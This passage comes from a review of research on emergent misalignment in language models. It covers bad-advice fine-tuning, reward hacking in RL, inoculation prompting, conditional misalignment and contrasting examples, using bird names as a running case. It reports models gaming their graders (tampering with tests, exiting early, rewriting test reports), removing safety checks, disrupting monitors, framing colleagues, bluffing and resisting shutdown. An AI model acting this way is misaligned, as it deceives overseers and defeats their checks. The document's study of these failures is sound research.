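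This is the best evidence so far that training on harmful answers does more than general damage to a model, but the controls do not rule out every alternative. They match the prompts but not necessarily the length of the answers. The control answers are also ordinary good ones, much like those a chat model already gives, whereas wrong or malicious answers are unfamiliar as well as bad. Gupta and colleagues got misalignment rates of around 5% from odd but harmless data, so some of the 0.233 could come from oddness. A stricter control would use harmless answers that are as unusual and as long as the harmful ones.

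The average also covers more than the original phenomenon. One of the 13 datasets consists of openly evil answers, which is not a narrow task, but leaving out any single dataset changed the models' scores only modestly. For four of the eight behaviours, complying with harmful or hostile prompts counts as misalignment, whereas the original finding was about harm to users who had asked for nothing harmful. But refusal rates changed by only a few percentage points on average, so a general loss of refusal is unlikely to explain the result.

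Susceptibility varied widely between models. Ministral-3-14B had an average shift of 0.565, but it also lost 6.7 points of capability and shifted by 0.275 after training on *secure* code, so part of its average shift probably reflects damage to the model. Gemma-4-31B shifted by only 0.079 and Qwen3.8-27B by 0.001. The adapter changed the attention layers in only a quarter of Qwen3.8's network, which may explain its small shift. Unlike Schreiber and Goldstein, Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship between susceptibility and model size. They trained each combination only once, so they could not measure how much the results vary between runs.

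The standard eight questions measured overall severity reasonably well; their scores had a rank correlation of 0.84 with the average shift. They were much worse at showing which behaviours had changed. When two fine-tuned models had identical scores, the largest difference between them in any one behaviour was typically 0.28. Most of the large differences were in deception, which was also the behaviour that harmful training increased most.

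Under these conditions, training on insecure code produced an average misalignment rate that rounded to zero on the standard questions across the eight open models, compared with about 20% in the first GPT-4o experiments. Discrimination still rose by 0.18, but there was no prompt-matched control, so some of that increase may come from training on code in general. Bad advice and other conversational datasets had larger effects, which remained after comparison with good answers to the same prompts. Emergent misalignment is therefore real, but how far it spreads depends on the model and on how closely the new situation resembles the training data.

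## Rewarding cheating and rewarding good conduct

Developers don't normally train a model to give bad advice on purpose, but they can unintentionally train it to reward hack, which means getting a high score by exploiting the grader instead of doing the task. For example, a developer may reward a coding model whenever its program passes a set of tests. If the model can tamper with the tests more easily than it can solve the problem, training will favour tampering. *School of Reward Hacks* (Taylor, Chua and colleagues, 2025) reported that learning to cheat on harmless tasks can lead to misaligned behaviour elsewhere. Later studies looked at models that learn to cheat through reinforcement learning, and at whether the effects of rewarding good conduct spread in the same way.

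### How training can strengthen a trait that nobody rewards

Reinforcement learning makes a model's high-scoring answers more likely. A trait therefore becomes more common if answers that have it score better, on average, than answers that don't. If a share p of the answers have the trait, one small training step changes its log-odds by roughly

Δ log(p / (1 − p)) ≈ η(r₁ − r₀),

where r₁ is the average reward of answers with the trait, r₀ is the average reward of the others and η is the size of the step.

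Training can make a trait more common even if the trait doesn't earn the reward itself. Suppose that cheating always earns a reward of 1, and that honest attempts at a hard problem succeed 5% of the time. Suppose some of the model's answers also show a disregard for instructions, and the model cheats in 40% of those but in only 10% of the rest. The average reward is then 0.43 for answers that show disregard and 0.145 for the others, so training makes disregard more common even though the grader checks only whether the tests pass. Here, cheating and disregard are correlated in the model's own answers rather than in a dataset that someone else wrote.

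This formula simplifies the process and covers only answers to the training tasks. Whether the disregard also appears in other conversations depends on whether the model uses the same features there.

### More deception without broad misalignment

The OpenAI team that trained GPT-4o on bad advice also studied models that cheat on programming tasks. One was a version of o3-mini trained with a grader that didn't detect when the model modified the tests. By the end of reinforcement learning, it cheated about 80% of the time. A matching model, trained on the same kind of tasks with a stricter grader, almost never cheated. The team also fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 synthetic answers that changed the tests, skipped them or hard-coded the expected results, and trained another copy on honest answers.

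All of these models scored 0% on the team's main misalignment test, on which models trained on bad advice had scored around 60%. But the cheating models did worse on more specific tests. In the first, the team asked questions that required tools the model didn't have, to see whether it would answer confidently anyway. In the second, the team gave the model chances to remove safety checks that stood in the way of an objective. In the third, the team asked about events after the model's training data ended. The cheating GPT-4o did substantially worse than the honest one on all three, and the cheating o3-mini did worse on the first two.

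o3-mini became more likely to bluff about tools over the course of training when trained with the weak grader, but less likely when trained with the strict one, so reinforcement learning on code was not enough to cause the bluffing.

Training GPT-4o on cheating activated the toxic persona latent more than training on honest answers did, but less than training on bad advice had. The team also found a latent for deception and another for descriptions of crimes. Adding either to the original GPT-4o raised its scores on all three tests, whereas adding the toxic persona latent did not increase bluffing about tools. Cheating and bad advice therefore seem to strengthen overlapping but different sets of features, which would explain why training on cheating mostly led to deception, while training on bad advice made the model act like a comic-book villain.

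### Anthropic's experiment and an open reproduction

MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported a broader effect in November 2025. They taught models about several ways to cheat, then trained them with reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's production training where the cheats worked. The models learned to cheat and, at about the same point in training, began to misbehave in other ways, such as trying to sabotage safety work. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026), treat this timing as evidence of a broad shift in the models' behaviour. The timing suggests such a shift, but other changes at the same stage of training could also explain it. A form of inoculation prompting, in which the training prompt asks for the bad behaviour, reduced the spread.

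Outside researchers don't have Anthropic's models or the details of its training, so Golechha, Black and Bloom rebuilt the experiment with open models at the UK AI Security Institute. Their paper, *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, used Olmo 3 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models with 20 and 120 billion. The coding problems were hard enough that Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved only about 5% of them.

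The model could cheat in three ways in the training environment. It could return an object that counts as equal to anything, so every comparison with the right answer succeeded. It could end the program with a success code before the tests ran. Or it could add a file that rewrote the test report to say "passed". The model got most of its reward for passing the tests and a smaller amount for putting its reasoning in the right format.

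The models learned about these cheats in two ways. In the prompted version, the instructions described the cheats and told the model not to use them. In the document version, the researchers fine-tuned the model on about 70,000 invented news articles, blog posts and research papers that described the cheats, and the later coding prompts didn't mention them. All four models learned to cheat in most of the prompted runs. In the document version, both Olmo models learned to cheat, but neither GPT-OSS model did.

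The researchers then adapted six misalignment tests from the Anthropic study. Before running them, they changed the grading so that answers that were gibberish or misread the question no longer counted as misaligned. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers on four of the tests for some of the most misaligned runs. The overall score matches a simple average of all six tests, and the other two added almost nothing to it.

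| Model and source of knowledge | Betley and colleagues' questions | Questions about alignment | Disrupting a monitor | Framing a colleague | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, prompt | 2.1 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 18.0 | 4.0 |
| Olmo 32B, prompt | 1.2 | 3.0 | 7.0 | 27.0 | 6.4 |
| GPT-OSS 20B, prompt | 1.3 | 1.0 | 18.0 | 4.0 | 4.1 |
| Olmo 7B, documents | 2.5 | 5.5 | 4.0 | 65.0 | 12.8 |
| Olmo 32B, documents | 2.1 | 1.5 | 9.0 | 25.0 | 6.3 |

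The spread was real but uneven. In the most misaligned run in the table, the test about framing a colleague accounts for more than four-fifths of the overall score. The control for that run, a model that went through the same reinforcement learning with the cheats disabled, also became more misaligned, so the run's score overstates the effect of cheating. The increase in Olmo 32B was clearer. When the researchers accidentally combined the documents with the prompt, three models became significantly more misaligned, but GPT-OSS 120B became significantly less so.

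Golechha and colleagues also noticed that with a high KL penalty, which discourages the model from moving far from its starting point, Olmo 32B more often cheated while its written reasoning described an honest attempt at the problem. They saw more misalignment without the penalty, when the reasoning discussed the cheat openly. They suggest that a model which cheats without reasoning about it may have memorised the trick. Another possibility is that open plans to cheat are part of the rewarded answer, so training strengthens the planning as well as the cheat. But the pattern isn't consistent, since Olmo 7B had an overall score of 4.0% without the penalty and 4.3% with the highest one.

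### Why the results differ

The choice of tests explains part of the apparent disagreement. The open models gave few misaligned answers to general questions, even when they often framed a colleague or disrupted a monitor. If the reproduction had used only Betley and colleagues' questions, as OpenAI's main test largely did, it would have found little misalignment. OpenAI also found more sabotage of oversight when it tested for that behaviour. In both cases, training on cheating mainly affected situations in which the model could gain something by deceiving people or getting round a check. These situations are more like cheating on a test than questions about dinner guests or boredom are, so the distance account from the previous section could explain the pattern.

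The documents may also have caused some of the misalignment. Anthropic reported that training on documents about cheating didn't raise misalignment by itself, but in the reproduction it did for Olmo 32B and GPT-OSS 120B, before any reinforcement learning. The researchers had written these documents without emphasising or denying a link between cheating and misalignment, but an article about a model that cheats still describes what kind of model does such things. Rewards can't have caused a rise at that stage, so for those two models it has to be subtracted from any later misalignment total to isolate the effect of rewards.

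In the prompted version, every rewarded cheat also broke an explicit instruction, so training rewarded cheating and disobedience together. Similarly, every insecure answer in the original code dataset also worked against the user. The prompted runs produced more of the most extreme individual answers, although some document runs had higher overall rates. OpenAI's o3-mini learned to cheat from a grader that failed to catch the cheating, which gives less reason to connect cheating with defiance.

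Earlier post-training may also matter. The Olmo models in the document version had only brief instruction tuning before they learned to cheat, whereas o3-mini and GPT-OSS had been through OpenAI's longer training. A model whose behaviour is less settled may change more easily. The GPT-OSS results can't confirm this, because the two models never learned to cheat from documents alone and the larger one didn't cheat consistently in the prompted version.

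### Rewarding fifteen good traits

Jagadeesh and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether the effects of rewarding good conduct also spread. They chose 15 traits, including truthfulness, openness to correction, fairness and caution about serious harm. A language model wrote realistic conversations, each built around one trait and one of 12 domains, such as health, law, engineering or creative writing. Each conversation had its own grading criteria. In one example, a user preparing a blog post asks whether a clinical trial that the model had cited is real. In a good answer, the model withdraws the claim, doesn't invent another source and explains what the evidence supports.

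The researchers replaced 5% of a standard reinforcement learning mixture with these conversations. They compared the resulting model with one trained on the standard mixture alone, using the same amount of computation. On held-out conversations about seven of the traits, the average score rose from 0.406 to 0.607. The new model also did better on 44 of 53 other tests, and its average across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. After correction for the number of tests, 30 of the improvements and three of the declines were statistically significant.

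In one example, a user wanted to improve a program that detects abusive comments, and the available tests checked only for a high accuracy score. The baseline model suggested replacing the evaluation code with a function that always returned a high score, while the model trained on good traits suggested training a better classifier.

The reward mattered more than the conversations. In a further run, the researchers used the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and instruction-following instead of the traits. Scores did not improve significantly on any of ten representative tests, whereas rewarding the traits improved seven of them. This control is stricter than those in most studies of emergent misalignment, because the prompts were identical and the model wrote its own answers in both runs.

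### Training on health alone

The 12 domains overlap with many of the tests, so the researchers trained another model whose special 5% came only from health conversations. They then tested it outside health.

| Test outside health (higher is better) | Baseline | Health-only training |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding cheating on impossible coding tasks | 0.136 | 0.400 |
| Avoiding deception in written reasoning | 0.595 | 0.663 |
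| Questions about alignment | 0.940 | 0.983 |
| General misalignment | 0.840 | 0.877 |

The model improved on 17 of 19 tests, and the average gain across all 19 was 11.3 points. Fourteen of the improvements were statistically significant, but the change in general misalignment was not (p = 0.27). The largest gain in the table was on coding tasks that a model can pass only by cheating, though the score on those tasks remained low. In another run, the researchers left health and science out of the special data, and the model still improved on health and mental health tests.

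These results show that good conduct can spread across subjects, but not that it spreads between unrelated behaviours. Admitting that a medical citation is doubtful and admitting that a coding task is impossible are both forms of honesty. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that their tests may share features with the rewarded traits, and regard this as part of their hypothesis. On this view, training on health conversations can make a model more honest about code because the model uses some of the same features in both subjects. Training on bad car advice can lead a model to recommend robbery for the same reason.

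The researchers' comparison of existing models only modestly supports the idea that one trait drives all this behaviour. Across 13 OpenAI models and 33 alignment tests, the average rank correlation between tests was 0.107, falling to 0.063 after they allowed for general ability. Both values were above chance but small. Even two tests of reward hacking, EvilGenie and School of Reward Hacks, did not correlate strongly. Several partly separate traits would fit these results better than a single scale from good to bad.

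### Caution and ability as side effects

Rewarding good traits also raised the model's refusal rate, from 13.2% to 23.9% on the alignment tests and from 1.5% to 2.7% in ordinary conversations. Caution is often the right response in the training conversations, so some of the increase may come from an unintended link between caution and refusal. But refusals don't account for most of the improvement. When the researchers kept only the prompts that both models answered, the new model still did better on 19 of 20 tests.

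Its scores also rose by 4.7 points on a set of graduate-level science questions and by 7.1 points on a software engineering test. These gains should reassure anyone who fears that alignment training makes models less useful, but they make the health results harder to interpret, because a more capable model will give more accurate medical answers whatever its character. Greater ability is a less plausible explanation for the drop in cheating.

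Samyani and Jozdien repeated the experiment with open models and their own synthetic conversations in *Beneficial Trait RL* (2026). On GPT-OSS-20B, the good traits carried over to new domains and other alignment tests, and the model resisted prompts that told it to play a harmful character. The results were much weaker on two other models. Samyani and Jozdien suspect that their data wasn't good enough to improve those models, or that newer models had less room to improve.

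Developers can encourage good conduct to spread through explanation as well as rewards. Kutasov and colleagues (2026), whose work Jagadeesh and colleagues discuss, found in *Teaching Claude Why* that documents explaining the reasons for good behaviour improved a model's conduct in new situations more than demonstrations alone did. Some of the benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude also explains why the model should act in certain ways, whereas an earlier version listed separate principles. Explanations could help particularly with correlated features, because a demonstration of a cautious answer may fit several rules, and a stated reason can help the model learn the intended one.

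### Resistance to harmful prompts and harmful training

If good traits affect behaviour in many situations, they might also be harder to dislodge. Jagadeesh and colleagues first tried prompts telling both models to act as a careless medical adviser. Across five health and mental health tests, the baseline model's average score fell from 0.395 to 0.144, while the score of the model trained on good traits fell from 0.455 to about 0.336. A prompt asking for careful medical advice helped both models by about the same amount, so the training hadn't simply made the model ignore instructions about its role.

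They then fine-tuned models on inaccurate or unsafe medical answers.

| Test | Fall in the model before reinforcement learning | Fall in the model trained on good traits |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| General misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Questions about alignment | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Following OpenAI's rules for models | 0.27 | 0.16 |

Both models learned to give worse medical advice, but the damage spread much less to other subjects in the model trained on good traits. This is close to what a developer would want, since it weakens the link between the narrow behaviour and the broad one. However, the comparison model had not been through reinforcement learning, and the researchers point out that a long run of standard reinforcement learning might have protected the model just as well. To test this, they would need to give the same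 harmful training to the baseline from their other experiments.

Stronger resistance would also be unwelcome if the training had reinforced the wrong traits. A model whose learned cheating had become equally persistent would be harder to repair. Jagadeesh and colleagues warn about this kind of "lock-in".

### Varied training and the pursuit of reward

Two models can earn the same reward for an honest answer, one because it has become more honest and the other because it has learned what the grader rewards. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal way to measure what makes such traits more or less common during training. The method is meant to let researchers test arguments about these changes, which have so far been mostly qualitative. An earlier toy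 model, *Physics of RL*, suggests that more varied training makes one such trait, the pursuit of reward itself, more likely to emerge.

The log-odds formula roughly explains why. Suppose a model trains for N steps, split equally among K environments. A trick that works in only one environment gains about η(r₁ − r₀)N/K in log-odds, while a strategy that helps equally in all of them gains about η(r₁ − r₀)N. These gains are equal when there is one environment, but with 100 the general strategy gains 100 times as much, so it can overtake the trick even if it was much rarer at the start. Working out what the grader rewards is one such strategy, since it helps in every environment that has a grader.

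In *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking reasoning can start out very rare and still dominate by the end of training if the training is diverse enough. On a log-log plot of initial frequency against training diversity, a nearly straight line separates the cases where it comes to dominate from those where it doesn't.

Evidence from real models is mixed. Apollo Research and OpenAI tested versions of a model from different stages of reinforcement learning. They used synthetic documents to teach each version that its grader wanted one thing and another authority, such as its users, wanted something else. They found that reward-seeking can increase during training. vigji repeated the test on Olmo 3 in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (2026) and did not find this increase.

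This matters for beneficial-trait training, because a model could do well in all 12 domains either by being honest and careful or by recognising a test of honesty and care. Jagadeesh and colleagues checked for the second possibility using 16 tests based on real user traffic, which look less like evaluations. The trained model did better on 14 of them, so the improvement isn't confined to artificial tests. But the average gain was 3.6 points, compared with 9.1 across all 53 tests. The gain may be smaller because real traffic contains fewer difficult cases, or because some of the good conduct depends on the model recognising a test.

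## Old bird names and the effect of contrasting examples

When two features appear together in some training examples, a model can learn from the rest of the dataset which feature a behaviour goes with. Researchers have studied this with outdated bird names, which are convenient because they are harmless and their effect on a model is easy to recognise.

In *Weird generalization and inductive backdoors* (December 2025), Betley, Cocola and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on requests to name a bird, each answered with one of 208 names from Audubon's *Birds of America* (1838) that are no longer in use. The model took on a broad 19th-century persona, as Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues describe in *Homeopathic Learning* (2026). The old names fit both a narrow rule, "use these names for birds", and a broad one, "answer as someone from the 19th century would". The effect was much weaker in an open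 model, and Qwen3-8B showed no significant effect.

In the same paper, Betley, Cocola and colleagues wrote 90 questions with harmless answers that match Hitler's biography, such as Wagner for a favourite composer. Every question asked for the answer in an unusual format, and the dataset also included 3,000 ordinary examples without that format. After training on both sets, GPT-4.1 adopted the Hitler persona only when a prompt asked for the format. After training on the 90 examples alone, it also adopted the persona without the format, so the ordinary examples had limited when the persona appeared.

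### Asking for the unwanted behaviour

A developer may want a model to learn only one of two features but have no examples that separate them. Inoculation prompting is a way to do this by changing the prompts. The developer adds an instruction that asks for the unwanted feature during fine-tuning, then leaves that instruction out when people use the model. Tan and colleagues and Wichers and colleagues described the method in October 2025, in separate papers with the main title *Inoculation Prompting*.

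Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on school mathematics questions with answers written in Spanish and all in capital letters, and the model learned both habits. When every training prompt also contained the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered other questions in English, often in capitals. When the prompts instead contained an instruction to capitalise, it answered in Spanish and almost never used capitals.

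The method also reduced emergent misalignment. The instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly lowered the rate of misaligned answers after training on insecure code, on cheating or on unpopular aesthetic preferences. The models still learned the narrow behaviour. The wording had to describe the problem. An instruction that mentioned subtle errors in the model's code worked, but a very similar one that mentioned only that users ask for code did not.

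The likely reason is that the instruction makes the training answers less surprising. Suppose a model gives a bad answer a probability of 1% without the instruction and 50% with it. The loss on that answer, −log p, is then 0.7 instead of 4.6, so training has much less to gain by changing the weights. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) measures how much of an answer y to a prompt x an instruction s accounts for by

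A = log p(y | x, s) − log p(y | x),

which is 3.9 in this example.

If this explanation is right, the best instructions should be those that most reliably produce the bad behaviour before training. Wichers and colleagues found this pattern in four of the five cases they tested, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90. In the fifth case, they used a base model that didn't follow the instructions, so none of the instructions produced the behaviour before training.

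Wichers and colleagues also tested the method on an ordinary false correlation. They taught Llama 3 8B to score restaurant reviews, using a dataset in which reviews that mentioned ambience always had high scores and all others had low ones. The test reviews reversed this pattern, so a model that relied on ambience did badly. They recovered most of the lost accuracy by telling the model during training that reviews about ambience get higher scores. Making the same claim about food or shoe size helped much less.

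Inoculation requires the developer to know the unwanted behaviour in advance, and small changes in the wording of the instruction can matter a lot. In an experiment on sycophancy, an instruction to "behave as if" the user's solution was correct worked much better than one to "respond as if" it was. Inoculation also made two of six models more likely to misbehave when asked to.

MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic ran the largest practical test of inoculation, with models that learned to cheat during reinforcement learning. According to *Conditional misalignment*, they reported that inoculation reduced the resulting misalignment by 75–90%, and Anthropic has started using it to train Claude.

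### Misbehaviour that returns with a cue

Anthropic's tests left out the instruction used in training. *Conditional misalignment*, by Dubiński and colleagues, examines what happens when a test prompt resembles the training prompts. The title refers to broad misbehaviour that appears only when a prompt contains some cue from the training data.

GPT-4.1 was fine-tuned on insecure code with the "malicious, evil assistant" instruction. Without a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation), the inoculated models seemed aligned on the standard questions. But they gave misaligned answers under some harmless system prompts, including "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". The original GPT-4.1 and a version trained on secure code did not give misaligned answers under the same prompts.

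They then inoculated GPT-4.1 against the Hitler persona with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Without inoculation, the model called itself Hitler 31% of the time when a prompt asked for the unusual format. Inoculation largely prevented this in nine of ten training runs, but restoring the instruction raised the rate to nearly 100%. Even "Never adopt any unexpected characters" often brought the persona back, though results varied widely between runs. A different inoculation instruction, about well-known people of the 20th century, was safer because only very similar wording reversed its effect.

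A prompt with the opposite meaning can share most of its words and much of its internal representation with the original. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) compared prompts by the internal states they produce. The closer a prompt's state was to that of the training context, the more of the suppressed behaviour it brought back. This similarity between states predicted the effect better than similarity between the texts alone, which fits Li and colleagues' finding about distance from the training data.

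Related cues can work even when the original instruction contains an invented word. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) used such a word to mark risky advice during training. Telling the model instead that it was in quarantine, a sandbox or a simulation raised misalignment on questions similar to the training data from 21% to between 38% and 51%. The same prompts had no effect before the training on risky advice.

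Ordinary examples can also hide misalignment without any inoculation. *Conditional misalignment* mixed insecure code with helpful chat answers. Even when 90% of the examples were insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4% of the time, but this rose to 25.0% when the prompt asked for the answer as a piece of Python text. In another experiment, a fifth of the training examples were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were safe recipes without fish. None of the model's answers to a user bored on a road trip were misaligned, but 8.7% were when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

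These results don't contradict Anthropic's, because the training differed in ways that seem to matter. In Anthropic's reinforcement learning, the models wrote their own answers and reasoned before giving them. Dubiński and colleagues approximated the use of self-written answers by training GPT-4.1 on wrong trivia answers it had generated. Under the exact training instruction, 11.6% of its answers to the standard questions were misaligned, compared with 21.6% when another model had written the training data. In a similar test on DeepSeek-V3.1, keeping the written reasoning in the training data lowered the rate from 6.3% to 3.1%. Some misalignment remained in both tests. Anthropic's reduction of 75–90% applies to behaviour without the instruction, and is therefore weak evidence of how the models would respond to prompts that resemble it.

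### Adding modern bird names

In all these experiments, the bad examples could change the model by themselves, and the clean ones only limited where the change appeared. Clarke and colleagues found cases where the bad examples had very little effect until clean ones were mixed in. They call this homeopathic learning, after the mistaken belief that diluting a remedy makes it stronger.

The researchers trained a model on 600 requests for the name of a bird, each beginning with the user name Michael and answered with one of Audubon's outdated names. They then added requests from users called James or Alice, answered with current names from the same book. For example, Michael might get "Swallow-tailed Hawk" and Alice "Sharp-shinned Hawk". After training, they asked the model ten general questions, such as how many states the US has, and used a judge model to classify whether each answer came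 from a 19th-century persona.

After training on the 600 old-name examples alone, Qwen3-8B showed the persona in 8.1% of its answers to Michael. Adding 20,000 current-name examples raised the rate to 71.9%, even though those examples contained nothing distinctively 19th-century. In Gemma-3-4b, the rate reached 77.3%. The rate for James and Alice stayed at about 6% or below in both models.

The judge was lenient, so the percentages are probably too high. When the researchers checked 220 of Gemma's flagged answers by hand, they found a coherent persona in only 55.5%. Many of the others contained scattered archaic or historical phrases. But these phrases also appeared only in answers to Michael, so they are still evidence of a link to the name.

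Adding examples also lengthened the training. The researchers therefore trained Gemma for the same number of steps on the same total number of examples, but with only 100 old names, and the persona rate was 7.7%. Longer training is therefore not a sufficient cause by itself. The researchers didn't test 600 old names alone over the same number of steps. They ran the equivalent test only in a related experiment with number sequences, where the extra steps had no effect.

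The kind of contrast mattered too. In a further test, 4% of 5,000 examples had old names, and the researchers varied the rest.

| Answers given to James and Alice | Persona rate for Michael, Qwen3-8B | Persona rate for Michael, Gemma-3-4b |
|---|---|---|
| Modern names for the same birds | 60.1% | 74.3% |
| Names from Audubon's book still in use | 39.8% | 32.0% |
| Other modern bird names | 41.0% | 45.7% |

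The closest contrast, between the old and modern names of the same bird, had the largest effect. That effect grew to 77.5% in Qwen3-8B after the researchers corrected five wrong species in their list. In separate runs, general instruction data without bird names had almost no effect.

### Fewer cheating examples and more misalignment

Clarke and colleagues found the same pattern with inoculated examples of cheating. They took tasks from School of Reward Hacks, in which the assistant exploits a stated grading rule, and added an instruction that the assistant's only goal was to pass the grading script. For the clean examples, they had Qwen3-8B answer other tasks from the same dataset under an ordinary assistant prompt.

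Every training set had 970 examples, so adding clean answers meant removing cheating ones. When all 970 showed cheating, 6.7% of the model's answers to general questions were misaligned under the inoculation prompt, compared with 4.3% before training. When only a fifth (194) showed cheating and the other 776 were clean, the rate was 15.7%. In one answer, this model told a user whose niece might have swallowed a button battery to just wait.

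After training on the mixture, the rate under the ordinary assistant prompt was 4.5%, about the same as before training. An unfamiliar instruction that resembled the inoculation prompt but didn't mention grading raised it to 9.5%. The reported rates come from the worst of five checkpoints in each run, which inflates them slightly. Training on clean data alone gave 5.4% by this method, so the rise to 6.7% after training only on cheating is barely distinguishable from no effect. The rise to 15.7% is much clearer, though it comes from one small model with three runs per setting.

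Here, less closely matched clean data still had some effect. The rate was 9.7% with the Alpaca instruction set instead of the model's own answers, and 6.0% with school mathematics problems.

### How a regression divides the credit

Clarke and colleagues explain these results with ridge regression, a method that fits data while keeping its coefficients small. Each training example i has a task feature uᵢ, such as a request for a bird name, and a trigger feature vᵢ, such as the name Michael. The amount of the trait in its answer is

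yᵢ = β_task uᵢ + β_name vᵢ + noise,

and the fit chooses the two coefficients that minimise

Σ (yᵢ − β_task uᵢ − β_name vᵢ)² + λ(β_task² + β_name²).

The penalty λ stands for fine-tuning's tendency to stay close to the original model. The researchers assume that the model represents the task much more strongly than the name, since the name is only one word of the prompt.

Suppose that the task has a strength of 3, the name has a strength of 1, and they always appear together with a trait of 1. With a very small penalty, the fit needs

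3β_task + β_name = 1.

Many pairs of coefficients satisfy this. If the name gets all the credit, β_name = 1 and the sum of squares is 1. The pair with the smallest sum of squares, 0.1, is β_task = 0.3 and β_name = 0.1. The task then contributes 3 × 0.3 = 0.9 of the trait, and the name contributes 0.1.

If Michael now asks how many states the US has, the prompt contains his name but no request for a bird. The model should show only a tenth of the trait, because most of what it learned is tied to requests for birds, which the test never includes.

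Adding examples with the task but neither the name nor the trait introduces the requirement 3β_task = 0, so the task can no longer explain the old names. The fit then sets β_task close to 0 and β_name close to 1, attributing the trait almost entirely to the name. Michael's question about the states should therefore bring out almost the whole trait, while Alice's should bring out none.

The general result for the share of the trait credited to the name is

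L = 1 / (1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + q·n_c)).

Here nₚ is the number of examples with the trait, n_c is the number of clean examples, and q runs from 0 for unrelated clean data to 1 for a perfect match. The constants a and c are λ divided by the squared strengths of the task and the name, so in this example a = λ/9 and c = λ. With λ = 1 and 100 examples of the trait, L is 0.10 without clean data, 0.52 with one clean example, 0.90 with ten and 0.98 with a hundred. If q is 0.1, ten clean examples have the same effect as one perfectly matched example.

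The formula explains why close contrasts worked best in the bird experiment and why general instructions did almost nothing. It also explains why a few old names would have little effect however many modern ones accompany them, since c/nₚ stays large. It doesn't predict how many examples are needed, and the real models needed thousands of clean examples before the persona became common.

An experiment with a small image classifier shows this shift in credit more directly. Clarke and colleagues added a white patch to pictures of the digits 0 to 4 and labelled them all 7. They also included the digits 5, 6, 8 and 9 with correct labels. The trained network classified 83.5% of unpatched digits from 0 to 4 as 7, so it had largely associated the label with their shapes. It classified only 9.8% of patched 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s as 7. After the researchers added 9,000 correctly labelled digits from 0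 to 4 without the patch, the network stopped misclassifying the unpatched ones, and the rate for patched 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s rose to 60.5%.

Psychologists have long known of something similar in animals. In the Rescorla–Wagner model of conditioning, an animal that always meets two cues together learns little about one if it already strongly associates the other with the outcome. Presenting the stronger cue without the outcome weakens that association, and the animal can then learn more about the weaker cue.

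The regression treats the trigger as faint, which is reasonable for a first name but less so for the two-sentence inoculation prompt, which describes the cheating. It also ignores the training algorithm. When the researchers replaced the usual optimiser with plain gradient descent, Qwen3-8B showed the 19th-century persona about equally often for Michael (8.8%) and for the other prompts (10.1%).

Not every dataset needs contrasting examples. Clarke and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B only on risky financial advice with the "malicious, evil assistant" instruction. Misalignment was 53.4% with the instruction and 11.3% without it, so the model had tied much of the behaviour to the instruction without seeing any clean data. The regression therefore plausibly explains how contrasting examples shift credit, but it doesn't fully explain when a model needs them.

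### Clean answers with and without the instruction

A developer can use the same principle to make inoculation work better. Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, studied six datasets in which a wanted feature, such as technical vocabulary, usually occurred with an unwanted one, such as harmful financial advice. Only 5% of the answers were free of the unwanted feature. The researchers repeated these answers until they made up a quarter of the training data, paired them with varied ordinary prompts, and used the inoculation prompt only for the rest.

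Compared with inoculating every example, this reduced the unwanted feature on prompts that didn't ask for it in all six cases, and preserved more of the wanted feature on average. It also lowered emergent misalignment in all three datasets of harmful advice. Repeating the clean answers just as often under the inoculation prompt helped less, so the prompt they were paired with mattered as well as their number.

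This resembles the setup that strengthened misalignment under the inoculation prompt in the cheating experiment. The model learns from clean answers under ordinary prompts that the unwanted behaviour doesn't belong there, but it can also learn to associate the behaviour with the instruction. The same training that protects ordinary use may therefore make behaviour worse whenever a prompt resembles the instruction.

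Clean answers under the inoculation prompt itself have the opposite effect. When Dymkiewicz and colleagues replaced up to half of the bad answers there with clean ones, the unwanted trait became less common under that prompt, roughly in proportion to the share replaced, though considerable misbehaviour remained. The regression also predicts this decline. Once other examples have ruled out the task as the source of the trait, the credit given to the instruction is the average amount of the trait in the examples that contain it, so making half of those examples clean cuts the credit by about half.

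### Auditing examples one at a time

A reviewer who reads the training examples one at a time would find nothing wrong with the bird names. The old names are harmless, and the newer ones are in current use. The link between Michael and the 19th century comes from the difference between the two groups of examples, which can't be seen in any single example.

Training a trial model on the suspicious examples alone can also mislead developers. A developer who trained one on only the 970 cheating examples would have seen almost no rise in misalignment, even under the inoculation prompt, and might have approved adding them to a larger mixture.

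People can read a whole dataset and still fail to predict how it will change a model's behaviour. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) used automated search to build 6,575 datasets that resemble ordinary instruction data but cause one of eight unexpected behaviours, such as resisting shutdown. On a sample of 64 datasets, machine learning researchers predicted a behaviour correctly 63% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A leading language model was correct 86% of the time. The search favoured datasets with side effects that were hard to predict, so people may do better on typical data. But such datasets also arise by accident. Ye and colleagues cite a dataset of business skills, used to train Claude Opus 4.7, that was found after release to have made the model less honest.

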